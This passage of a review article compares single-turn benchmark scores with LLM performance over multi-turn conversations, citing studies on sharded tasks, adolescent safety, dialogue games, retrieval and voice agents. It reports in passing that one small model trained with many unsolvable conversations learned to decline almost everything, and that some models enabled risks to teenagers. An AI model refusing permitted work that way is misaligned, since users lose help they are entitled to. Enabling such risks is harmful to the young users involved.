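The two versions score nearly the same on single-turn chat but differ by 14 points after a conversation. The version that does better after a conversation would rank second on an average of the three single-turn tests, with 54.4 against 57.3.

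Some of the improvement came from additional chat training, whether or not it covered several turns. In a variant with a slightly different mix of conversations, the multi-turn score rose from 10.0 to 20.7. When the researchers cut every training conversation to its first message, the score still rose to 16.9, so only about a third of the gain required training on several turns. IFEval and MMLU scores stayed about the same, instead of falling, when the researchers added the conversations at a later stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The multi-turn scores still improved.

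This favours the second of Epoch AI's explanations, at least for small models. A model's conversation and single-turn skills can diverge when its developer trains for only one of them. Leading developers presumably train for both, which would keep the correlation high among their models, though different training could weaken it. The two Olmo models in the main comparison, whose developers had used mostly single-turn data, also had the largest drops from AlpacaEval to the absolute multi-turn score.

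### When the answer depends on the earlier turns

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on risks to Chinese teenagers, using 715 single-turn items and 100 four-turn conversations. In the conversations, the earlier messages are essential for recognizing the risk. In one, the user says that only being named by a livestreamer counts as real support, then that a falling place on the fan leaderboard calls for more gifts. In the third message, the user admits to borrowing from a classmate and secretly taking family money. The last message mentions only a wish to send more gifts that night, so a model that has lost track of the third message may treat it as an ordinary question about a hobby.

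An LLM judge scored each single reply or whole conversation from −2 (clearly enabling the danger) to +2 (safe and helpful). Each conversation included the model's own earlier replies, but the user's messages were the same for all models.

Across 13 open models, the single-turn and multi-turn averages correlated at ρ = 0.73. This equals Epoch AI's median correlation between pairs of benchmarks, even though the single-turn and multi-turn tests here cover the same ten areas of risk and use the same scale and judge. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.9.

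| Model | Single-turn score | Rank | Multi-turn score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.14 | 1 | 0.65 | 3 (tied) |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 0.87 | 2 | 0.08 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.71 | 3 | −0.22 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.58 | 5 | 0.65 | 3 (tied) |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.46 | 6 | 1.31 | 1 |

These are the six best models on the single-turn items. The choice of items can't explain such a large change at the top of the ranking. On the single-turn items, InternLM2.5-20B's interval is 1.05 to 1.22, far above GLM-4-32B's interval of 0.34 to 0.58. On the conversations, GLM-4-32B's interval is 1.06 to 1.54, entirely above InternLM2.5-20B's interval of 0.38 to 0.91. The model with the safest single-turn score enabled some risk in 30% of the conversations, while another model did so in 13%.

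The judge could still be part of the explanation. A human annotator checked 150 of its scores and disagreed with 40, finding 38 of them too harsh. The check included no GLM models, so it can't show whether the judge scored the multi-turn winner, a GLM model, by the same standard as the others. The two parts also contain different questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of those differences from the effect of having several turns.

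Earlier turns matter in another way in dialogue games, where each move depends on what the other player has just said. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had models play 14 such games in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other guesses it. Copies of the same model play the different roles, and a program checks that they follow the rules and scores the result. The overall score combines the share of games a model finishes without breaking the rules with how well it plays those games.

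The researchers compared how five models ranked on the English results with how they ranked on other benchmarks. Kendall's τ was 0.60 with the LMArena leaderboard (now called Arena), 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches.

| Model | Dialogue games (English) | GPQA Diamond | HLE | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 39.8 | 82.7 |
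| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 49.8 | 83.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 87.0 | 26.7 | 44.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 91.2 | 40.5 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 90.1 | 37.7 | 83.4 |

Five models are too few to support Hakimov and colleagues' suggestion that the falling correlations mean agreement weakens as a benchmark gets further from conversation. If the models were in random order, a τ of 0.60 or higher would turn up 12% of the time. Much of the disagreement also comes from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which is third in the games but was 91st on LMArena. Without it, τ rises to 0.67 for GPQA Diamond and 0.33 for HLE, though it stays at zero for BrowseComp. Nemotron's third place is itself uncertain, because it leads the two models below it by less than 4 points in a single run with no estimate of chance error. The researchers themselves call the coefficients descriptive rather than significant.

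The gaps between the models in the table are more informative than their order. The five models score within 7 points of one another on GPQA Diamond, but their scores in the games span 27 points. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by less than a point on GPQA Diamond and by more than 7 in the games. This may be partly because GPQA Diamond has become too easy to separate such models. A reader who saw only the GPQA Diamond scores would expect these models to be much closer in dialogue than they were.

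### A wide field and a shortlist

One of the most optimistic results comes from an older generation of models. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested four versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 standard benchmarks. They also paid more than 2,000 people to compare the models' replies with those of GPT-3.5 in 11,291 single-turn samples and 2,081 conversations of 3 to 15 turns. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings, and a formula fitted to three of the models generally predicted the ratings of the fourth well. But ratings of safety and of resistance to adversarial prompts tended to fall as benchmark scores rose.

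The four models were very similar apart from their size. Any score that improves with size will rank them in the same order, so a knowledge quiz and a human judgement of a long chat can correlate perfectly even if they have nothing else in common. The study supports the claim that a much bigger model of the same family will also be better in conversation, but it provides little evidence about how two models of similar strength from different companies would compare.

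The effect of a narrower field is easy to calculate. Suppose overall scores and conversation scores correlate at r across a wide field. A buyer then draws up a shortlist on which the standard deviation of the overall scores is only u times as large. If conversation scores scatter around the trend as much as before, the correlation on the shortlist is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Narrowing the field to a shortlist reduces the variance in conversation scores that the overall score explains, r²u², but not the variance it leaves unexplained, 1 − r². The table shows the effect when the shortlist's overall scores have a fifth of the original standard deviation. It also gives the chance that two models picked at random are in the same order on both measures, which would be 50% if the measures were unrelated.

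| Correlation in the wide field | Pairs in the same order | Correlation on the shortlist | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 94% | 0.70 | 75% |
| 0.79 | 79% | 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.73 | 76% | 0.21 | 57% |

The formula is exact only for ordinary linear correlations, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the starting correlation. The overall score remains a useful guide to the models on a shortlist when that correlation is 0.98, as in TurnWise, but is little better than chance when it is 0.73, as in the adolescent safety benchmark.

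The adolescent safety results fit this pattern. Among the seven weakest models on the single-turn items, the correlation between single-turn and multi-turn scores is 0.86. Among the six strongest it is about −0.6, so the better single-turn models tended to be worse in conversation. Six models are too few to conclude that the relationship reverses at the top, since unrelated scores would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in four. But the correlation of 0.73 for the whole group clearly does not come from the order of the top six.

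Benchmarks also tend to measure the strongest models poorly. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examined five benchmarks for which it had question-level results, and each was most precise for models below the top tenth of its range. On one benchmark, where the models all had similar ability, raw accuracy correlated at only 0.21 with estimated capability. A test that can barely rank similar models on the ability it was built to measure is even less reliable for ranking them in conversation.

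More correlations between benchmarks would not help a buyer much in choosing from a shortlist. It would take about 175 models, far more than a buyer would shortlist, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.21 from zero. Testing the shortlisted models directly is far more efficient. In the adolescent safety benchmark, 100 conversations per model were enough to separate GLM-4-32B from InternLM2.5-20B, and to show that ranking them by single-turn scores put them in the wrong order.

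## The same task given at once or over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model the same task twice, once in a single message and once in pieces over several messages, and graded both attempts by the same rule. This design avoided the adolescent safety benchmark's problem of comparing different questions.

### How the experiment works

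The researchers took instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks and split each one into short pieces, called shards, that together contain the same information. In one instruction, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. The answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three.

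Sharding takes four steps. A language model marks the separate units of information in an instruction, and the researchers drop any instruction with fewer than three. The model then rewrites each unit as a shard, something a user might say, and puts the overall goal first. To check that no information is missing, the researchers run the original instruction, the shards as a single list, and the same list in shuffled order ten times each. They discard the instruction if either list scores below 80% of the original's score. Finally, two of the researchers read every sharded instruction and edit it by hand.

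In most of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees the whole instruction and the conversation so far, and it reveals at most one shard per turn, whichever best fits what the model has just written. Nobody tells the model that the first message is incomplete. The software grades each answer the model attempts. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the user has no shards left to reveal, and the model's final score is its best from any turn.

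The model gets each instruction in three conditions. In FULL, it gets the original instruction in one message. In CONCAT, it gets all the shards in one message, as a list. In SHARDED, it gets them over several turns. The difference in score between FULL and CONCAT shows how much the rewording lowers the score, and the difference between CONCAT and SHARDED shows how much spreading the shards over several turns lowers it.

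In the six tasks, models write Python functions (Code), database queries (Database), calls to software such as a music player (Actions), captions for tables (Data-to-Text) and summaries of about twenty documents (Summary), and solve school maths problems (Math). The experiment used 90 to 120 instructions per task and 15 models, and ran everything ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The first version of the paper, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, appeared in May 2025. The strongest models it tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now several generations old.

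### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

A model can give a different answer each time it gets the same instruction. From the scores S₁ to S_N of N runs, Laban and colleagues calculate three quantities:

average performance P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude and unreliability are calculated for each instruction and then averaged over instructions. Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its good runs, and unreliability is how much worse it does in its bad ones. Suppose a model averages 60 on ten instructions. If it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last, both are 90.

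Scores in SHARDED, where the models received the task over several messages, averaged 61% of those in FULL, where they received it all at once. Scores in CONCAT, where one message contained all the reworded pieces, averaged 95% of those in FULL, so the rewording explains little of the loss. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude (the 90th percentile score) fell by about 15%, from 76 points to 65, while unreliability (the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles) rose by 112%, from 24 points to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th and 10th percentile scores were 83 and 70 in FULL, and 71 and 20 in SHARDED.

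The loss of aptitude that Laban and colleagues call minor is small partly because of how they measure aptitude. Four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. On those, a model that solves an instruction in two runs out of ten has the same aptitude, 100, as a model that solves it every time. A fall from ten successes to two therefore increases measured unreliability without lowering aptitude.

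Models also differed much less in reliability when the task was spread over several messages. Unreliability ranged from 13 to 49 points in FULL, where the more able models were generally steadier, and from 44 to 63 points in SHARDED. A buyer who chose a strong model partly for its consistency on single-turn tests would have lost that advantage in these conversations.

### Nine similar scores on the Actions task

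On the Actions task, nine of the 15 models scored between 94.1 and 98.5 in FULL. The last column shows what share of its FULL score each model kept, averaged across all six tasks.

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Share kept, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5 | 98.4 | 72.0 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98.0 | 98.3 | 69.9 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 47.5 | 61% |
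| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 97.0 | 71.0 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1 | 92.2 | 52.4 | 56% |

The spread among the nine models is 4.4 points in FULL and 38.7 in SHARDED. The SHARDED spread is far larger than chance would produce with about 100 items. The FULL scores are also a poor guide to the models' order in SHARDED, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.27 between the two sets of scores. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B are less than half a point apart in FULL but 38 points apart in SHARDED.

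This is partly because the single-turn task is too easy to reveal differences between these models. Formatting may also contribute. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) point out in *Found in Conversation* that the grader for this task requires an exact format and rejects some answers with the right content. But all nine models got the format right nearly every time in FULL, so something about the conversation must have caused any formatting errors in SHARDED.

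### Why the average losses look alike

Laban and colleagues also found that strong and weak models get "equally lost". Average losses over all tasks ranged from 34% to 50%, or from 34% to 44% for the nine models above. This is still consistent with the Actions result because the models lose their points on different tasks. The table shows how much of their FULL scores two models kept.

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Command A |
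|---|---|---|
| Code | 84% | 62% |
| Database | 37% | 37% |
| Actions | 35% | 73% |
| Data-to-Text | 77% | 101% |
| Math | 82% | 70% |
| Summary | 81% | 20% |
| Average | 66% | 60% |

When tasks were spread over several messages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept half as much of its score as Command A did on Actions, but four times as much on Summary. Their average losses differed by 6 points. Someone who wanted a model to operate software through chat should have chosen a different one from someone who wanted a running summary of incoming documents, but the average loss would not have shown this.

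The models' order changes less when scores are averaged across tasks. Among the 13 models that completed all six tasks, average FULL and SHARDED scores correlate at ρ = 0.95, compared with 0.54 across all 15 models on Actions alone. The best and worst of the 13 are 35 points apart in FULL and 24 in SHARDED, because a high-scoring model loses more points from a similar percentage drop. Conversation therefore narrowed the differences in average scores, but on one task it widened the differences among models that had similar FULL scores.

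### Reminders, hints and lower temperature

If the models forgot earlier messages, repeating those messages should help. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating them on four of the tasks. In "snowball", the user repeats all earlier shards in every message. In "recap", the user sends one last message that says the model's earlier answers were wrong and lists every shard again.

| Model | FULL | SHARDED | Snowball | Recap |
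|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

Even the recap restored only about half of the loss, although the model then had all the information it would have had in FULL. But the transcript was also full of the model's own wrong answers. The recap is hard to use in practice because software can't predict which of a user's messages will be the last. Telling GPT-4o in advance that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask questions, raised its average by about one point.

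Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, improved reliability only when the whole task came in a single message. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability in FULL fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. In SHARDED it was still 29.7 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. These models are not perfectly repeatable even at zero, and a single different word in an early reply can change the rest of a conversation.

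### Whether a model's own replies cause the loss

The recap result and the timing of answers both suggest that a model's own earlier responses are a cause of the lower scores. On Code and Math, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. But the timing result is only a correlation, and instructions that lead a model to guess early may also be harder.

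Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the cause by editing conversations. They ran 627 sharded instructions from the same six tasks on GPT-4o and four newer models. They then replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its last reply again.

Across 2,973 conversations, erasing the models' own replies raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.041. The five models had lost 0.19 on average between FULL and SHARDED, so this recovered only about a seventh of the loss. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores on Actions rose by 0.223, and all five models improved. Scores on Code fell by 0.133, presumably because the erased replies contained code worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. On the tasks with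 right and wrong answers, half of the failed conversations succeeded after the edit, and 15% of the successful ones failed.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than in FULL. In 63.7% of them, at least one edit raised the score. But each conversation got about six edits, and the models' replies could vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, so some edits would have appeared to help by chance. To account for this, Li and colleagues compared each edit in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B against a rerun that changed nothing. The edits still scored 0.085 higher on average. Of 219 edits, 57 helped, 35 hurt and the rest made no difference. A model's earlier replies do cause some later failures, but a chat program that deleted them all would also delete much that the model needs.

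The same study compared the size of the losses.

| Model | Loss from FULL to SHARDED |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

Grok 4.5 had the highest FULL score but not the smallest loss, and Li and colleagues conclude that single-turn strength does not imply robustness in conversation. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the two smallest losses differ by only 0.027 and a model can lose more than another and still finish ahead. GPT-4o lost 28 points out of 100 in the earlier experiment but 19 in this one, which suggests that details such as grading only the final reply matter a good deal. Luna's loss should therefore be compared with GPT-4o's loss in this experiment, 0.193, and is about 30% smaller.

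### Users who change their minds

In all these conversations, the user only adds information. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also tests conversations in which users change their minds. The simulated user can reveal a detail (the restaurant must be vegan), revise one (Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch tasks (book a table instead of finding a restaurant). The researchers build each conversation backwards from a benchmark task, so that after six such changes the user wants what the original task requires. The benchmark's original grader can then check the final answer without an LLM judge.

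These are the percentages of tasks that nine models from 2025 and 2026 solved when they got each task all at once and after six changes.

| Model | Database queries, at once | After changes | Web research, at once | After changes | Software repair, at once | After changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 80 | 71 | 65 | 57 | 86 | 80 |
| GPT 5.2 | 77 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 80 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76 | 53 | 36 | 15 | 76 | 76 |
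| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75 | 72 | 51 | 40 | 86 | 84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 75 | 67 | 50 | 33 | 84 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 68 | 55 | 52 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT 5.1 | 72 | 66 | 49 | 34 | 72 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72 | 66 | 44 | 30 | 82 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 61 | 56 | 17 | 5 | 56 | 0 |

The single-turn scores predict the models' order when the task is spread over several messages almost perfectly for web research (ρ = 0.98) and hardly at all for database queries (ρ = 0.21). Single-turn scores ranged from 17 to 65 on web research, while seven of the nine models were within 5 points of each other on database queries.

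The largest gap is in software repair, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 were 2 points apart when they got the task at once and 84 points apart after the changes. The scores of zero partly reflect the test's limit of 100 steps per turn, which several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up searching through files. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 had 200 steps because they reached the limit more easily. Still, a real user would also count an agent that never finishes as a failure. With 50 tasks, small differences in this column mean little.

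On school maths, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Little of this drop came from receiving the problem in pieces. It scored 96.0% when the user only revealed details, 97.0% when the user only revised them, and 87.5% with two task switches. In the 2025 experiment, every model lost at least 15 points on maths problems from the same benchmark when the user revealed them gradually. The newer set-up revealed only two extra details, so the results aren't directly comparable, but recent models seem to have become much better at waiting for the rest of a simple problem.

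Models have more trouble after a switch. Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two reveals and 82% after two switches. Ambiguity may account for some of those errors, since the user states only what is new and the model must work out which earlier details still apply. But ambiguity can't explain all of the difficulty. On database queries with task switches, restating the user's full current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored on the task alone.

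### Systems that search before they answer

Many chat products use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and give the model the results along with the user's message. Spreading a task over several messages then changes both what the model reads from the user and what the search finds. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) took 750 questions that require facts from several documents and split each one across several messages. They tested ten models on these questions, with seven search methods and with no search, for a total of 1.5 million conversations.

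Scores fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all of the user's messages so far. Aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, while unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 points to 19.7. The original experiment showed the same pattern, with a larger drop in scores.

HippoRAG2, the search method with the best single-turn score, lost 6.8 of its 50.6 points in conversation, more than any other method. Handa and Azad conclude that single-turn quality does not predict robustness, but HippoRAG2 still had the best score in conversation, 3 points ahead of the next method. Among the models, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and ranked first in both settings. The losses changed the order lower in the ranking, where Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points and caught up with Llama-3.3-70B, which had been 5.1 points ahead.

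The comparison with CONCAT shows that systems fail for different reasons. BM25, a method that matches keywords, lost 11.7 points from the rewording alone, then regained 5.2 in conversation because each new message gave it another chance to find the right document. HippoRAG, which first has a language model pick out the names in a question, lost 1.4 points from rewording and 3.4 from the conversation. Even when a system found all the needed documents for both versions of a question, the answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower, so better searching would not remove the whole loss.

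### Objections to the simulated conversations

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is that real users don't hand out a prepared list of facts one by one. Laban and colleagues accept this and describe their experiment as a stress test rather than a measurement of natural dialogue. Their manual inspection found that errors by the simulated user or the grading software put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of conversations. They also argue that real conversations are probably worse, since people misunderstand things, get frustrated and sometimes want something impossible. That may be so, but people also help in ways the simulated user rarely did, and will often explain what is wrong with an answer.

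*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions that real patients asked in sequence. GPT-5 dropped from 75.2 points on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o dropped from 58.2 to 50.2, so the gap between them narrowed from 17.0 points to 8.8. The follow-up questions may be harder, so these drops don't isolate the effect of conversation as sharding does. But both models faced the same questions, and a buyer who compared only their first answers would have overestimated the difference between them on the follow-up.

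Another objection is that nobody reveals a request in such small pieces. To test this, Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into between two and eight shards. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points when the instruction came in one message, 49 when it came in two, and between 46 and 71 when it came in more. The size of the pieces mattered much less than whether the first message was complete. However, the instructions were unusually complex, and reliability might decline more gradually with simpler ones.

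The tasks are also all analytical, with answers that software can check or score. Laban and colleagues leave open whether models also do worse over several messages in creative writing. They did test translation, with the user sending two more sentences of a document at each turn, and found no drop in performance. A model can translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones, whereas one new condition can change an entire database query. This may also be why models did only slightly worse in conversation in TurnWise, where the last message never depended on the others.

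Scoring by the best attempt is more contentious. Laban and colleagues point out that it favours the SHARDED condition, because a model gets several tries. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that it rewards a model for guessing at every turn, the habit that gets models lost. Both points are right, and a model that sensibly waits for more information before answering gets no credit until the end of the conversation.

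For judging long conversations, the main weakness of these experiments is that most of their conversations are short. A typical sharded instruction has three to five pieces, and even the users who change their minds send only seven messages. In *FronTalk* (2026), however, conversations about building web pages can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Claude 4 Sonnet scored 76.1 when it got the whole task in one turn and between 42.0 and 47.8 over several turns, depending on how much it could write. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell less as the text grew. None of the experiments in this section includes the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, so how much the current leading models' scores drop is unknown.

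### Training that reduces the loss

Developers can train away some of the loss, at least in small models. Li, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for solving sharded problems and for declining to answer when the user had withheld essential information. Qwen3-8B kept 62.6% of its CONCAT score in conversation before this training and 75.1% after it. But when half of the training conversations for a smaller model were unsolvable, it learned to decline almost everything and kept only 27.4%.

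In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the effect of a model's earlier replies on its later ones. They trained the model to reduce the difference between each reply and what it would probably have written if it could see the user's messages but none of its own earlier replies. Qwen2.5-7B's SHARDED score rose from 52.8 to 66.1, while none of its FULL scores changed by more than 2.3 points.

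Chen and colleagues first trained each model to ask or wait when information was missing. They then ran it on the same problem in both formats and adjusted it until its final answer in conversation resembled its own answer when it saw everything at once. The table shows the results on maths.

| Model | FULL, before | FULL, after | SHARDED, before | SHARDED, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.5 | 58.3 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
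| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 73.8 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2 | 83.6 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.9 | 79.5 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 88.3 | 89.8 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

With a little extra training on the answer format, the improvement carried over to other tasks. On Actions, Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 42.4 to 85.0. The simulated user in training and testing was cooperative and never switched tasks, so these models might still struggle with the users that Tack and colleagues devised.

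The changes are large enough to reverse a ranking, but they would barely show up in single-turn tests. On these maths problems, the trained Llama 3.1 8B scores 14.5 points below the untrained Phi-4 when both get the whole problem at once, and 10.5 points above it when the user explains the problem over several messages.

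## Spreads on multi-turn subtasks compared with overall scores

Multi-turn tests also have overall scores, which can hide differences between models just as a general index can. Most of the larger tests report scores for their parts as well, so readers can compare the spread on each part with the spread on the whole. A spread is evidence of a difference between models only if it is wider than equally good models would produce by chance.

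### From MT-Bench to MultiChallenge

MT-Bench, a 2023 test, has 80 questions, each with one follow-up, and an LLM judge grades the replies out of ten. It was popular until models became too capable for it. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models score above nine, so their scores must be within a point of each other, however differently the models behave in longer conversations.

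Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) designed *MultiChallenge* to be a harder test. It has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, and the model writes only the last reply. In instruction retention, the model must follow a rule from the first message, such as never suggesting films rated 15 or 18. Inference memory requires it to use an earlier detail without a reminder. For example, a user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy while looking for a restaurant and later asks for dessert recipes. In version editing, the user goes back to an earlier draft of something, such as a schedule. Self-coherence tests whether the model stands by its own earlier statement when the user misstates it.

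For each conversation, a person wrote a yes/no question that an LLM judge can answer from the last reply alone, such as whether any recipe contains nuts. The researchers kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it. Human raters then scored the same six models.

| Category | Conversations | Lowest and highest score | Spread | Average spread of six equally good models |
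|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | 12.9 to 58.6 | 45.7 | 14 |
| Inference memory | 113 | 5.1 to 41.5 | 36.5 | 10 |
| Version editing | 41 | 4.9 to 39.0 | 34.1 | 15 |
| Self-coherence | 50 | 13.6 to 45.5 | 31.8 | 16 |
| Average of the four | 273 | 12.5 to 41.4 | 28.9 | 7 |

The models' scores are more spread out in each category than on the overall average, and each category's spread is at least twice what chance would produce. The ranking also changes by category. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1-preview by 4 points overall and by 24 on instruction retention, but trailed it by 15 on version editing. The 24-point lead is about three times its standard error, while the 15-point deficit is about one and a half times its standard error because version editing has only 41 conversations.

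Small categories can produce odd results. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 36.6 on version editing when an LLM judge did the grading, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 26.8. It scored 6.0 on self-coherence. Chance may partly explain this. The choice of conversations may too, because the researchers picked ones that six models, including Claude but not Llama 3.2 3B, tended to fail.

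Scale AI has since revised 54 of the tasks and changed the judge. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) report that inference memory now has the widest spread and the highest top score, 82.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. Version editing is still the hardest category, with an average of about 38.5 and a best score of 57.5. The top three models were within 2.5 points of one another overall. Gupta and Siegel wondered whether 66 might be a soft ceiling, but by April 2026 Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard listed Muse Spark at 75.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.4.

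The leaderboard's ranks are less certain than its 95% intervals suggest. Some intervals are as narrow as ±0.4 points, but for a score of 60% on 273 conversations, the choice of conversations alone would give about ±5.8. The published intervals presumably reflect only the variation between repeated runs. A model's settings can also affect its score as much as the choice of model does. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0 without thinking and 37.2 with maximum thinking, whereas thinking raised GPT-5.1's score by 12 points. Scale Labs does not explain Claude's drop.

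### One score for a whole phone call

The average score in MultiChallenge understates how much models differ. But in a test of voice agents, the overall score shows a gap that a narrower measure misses.

In most voice agents, speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model decides what to say and do, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests only the language model. GPT-5.6 Sol generated 490 scenarios for 49 agents in seven languages, and the researchers reviewed every scenario. They then tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

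In one scenario, the model being tested acts as an agent for a dairy cooperative and phones a farmer in Gujarati to ask how much milk to expect that evening. The model has 18 software tools and an operating document of nearly 39,000 characters. A simulated user plays the farmer from a private brief in which a cow has mastitis, so there will be no milk, and the farmer gives the reason only if asked.

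The model speaks first. The simulated farmer answers in a short sentence and moves at most one step through the brief per turn. In some scenarios, the software garbles a word or splits a sentence into several messages, as speech recognition sometimes does. The model can then speak, use tools or both. A mock database confirms the farmer's reason only if the model sends the right collection centre, the evening shift and the category "cattle health". Otherwise it returns "not recorded", and the model has to notice. The call ends when the model hangs up successfully, when the farmer decides it is over, or after the farmer has taken 30 turns.

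Half of the score is for the task. A program checks the tool calls, and an LLM judge checks whether the model followed rules written for the scenario, such as verifying the caller's identity before revealing anything. The other half is for the conversation. A separate judge, which isn't given the task, rates whether the model remembered what the caller had told it, kept the caller informed, and wrote text that a speech program could read aloud.

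| Model | Tool actions | Task | Conversation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.2 | 73.6 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Electron | 70.8 | 71.6 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.3 | 67.9 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6 | 62.4 | 54.2 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.5 | 62.9 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.2 | 62.8 | 36.3 | 49.5 |
| PhoneLLM | 28.2 | 35.2 | 31.6 | 33.4 |

Six of the seven models earned between 82.3% and 88.7% of the available points for choosing the right tool, but their overall scores span 24.4 points. A test of tool choice alone would have made these six models look similar. The gap widens on measures that cover more of the call, to 13 points for sending the right values to the tools and 31 points for getting the caller what they asked for.

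Conversation accounts for most of the overall gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8 27B. GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 10.8 points on the task and 37.8 on conversation. Mishra and colleagues weight the two equally, which they call a design choice rather than a finding, so conversation contributes 18.9 of the 24.4 points. If conversation counted for 20% of the overall score, the gap would be 16 points.

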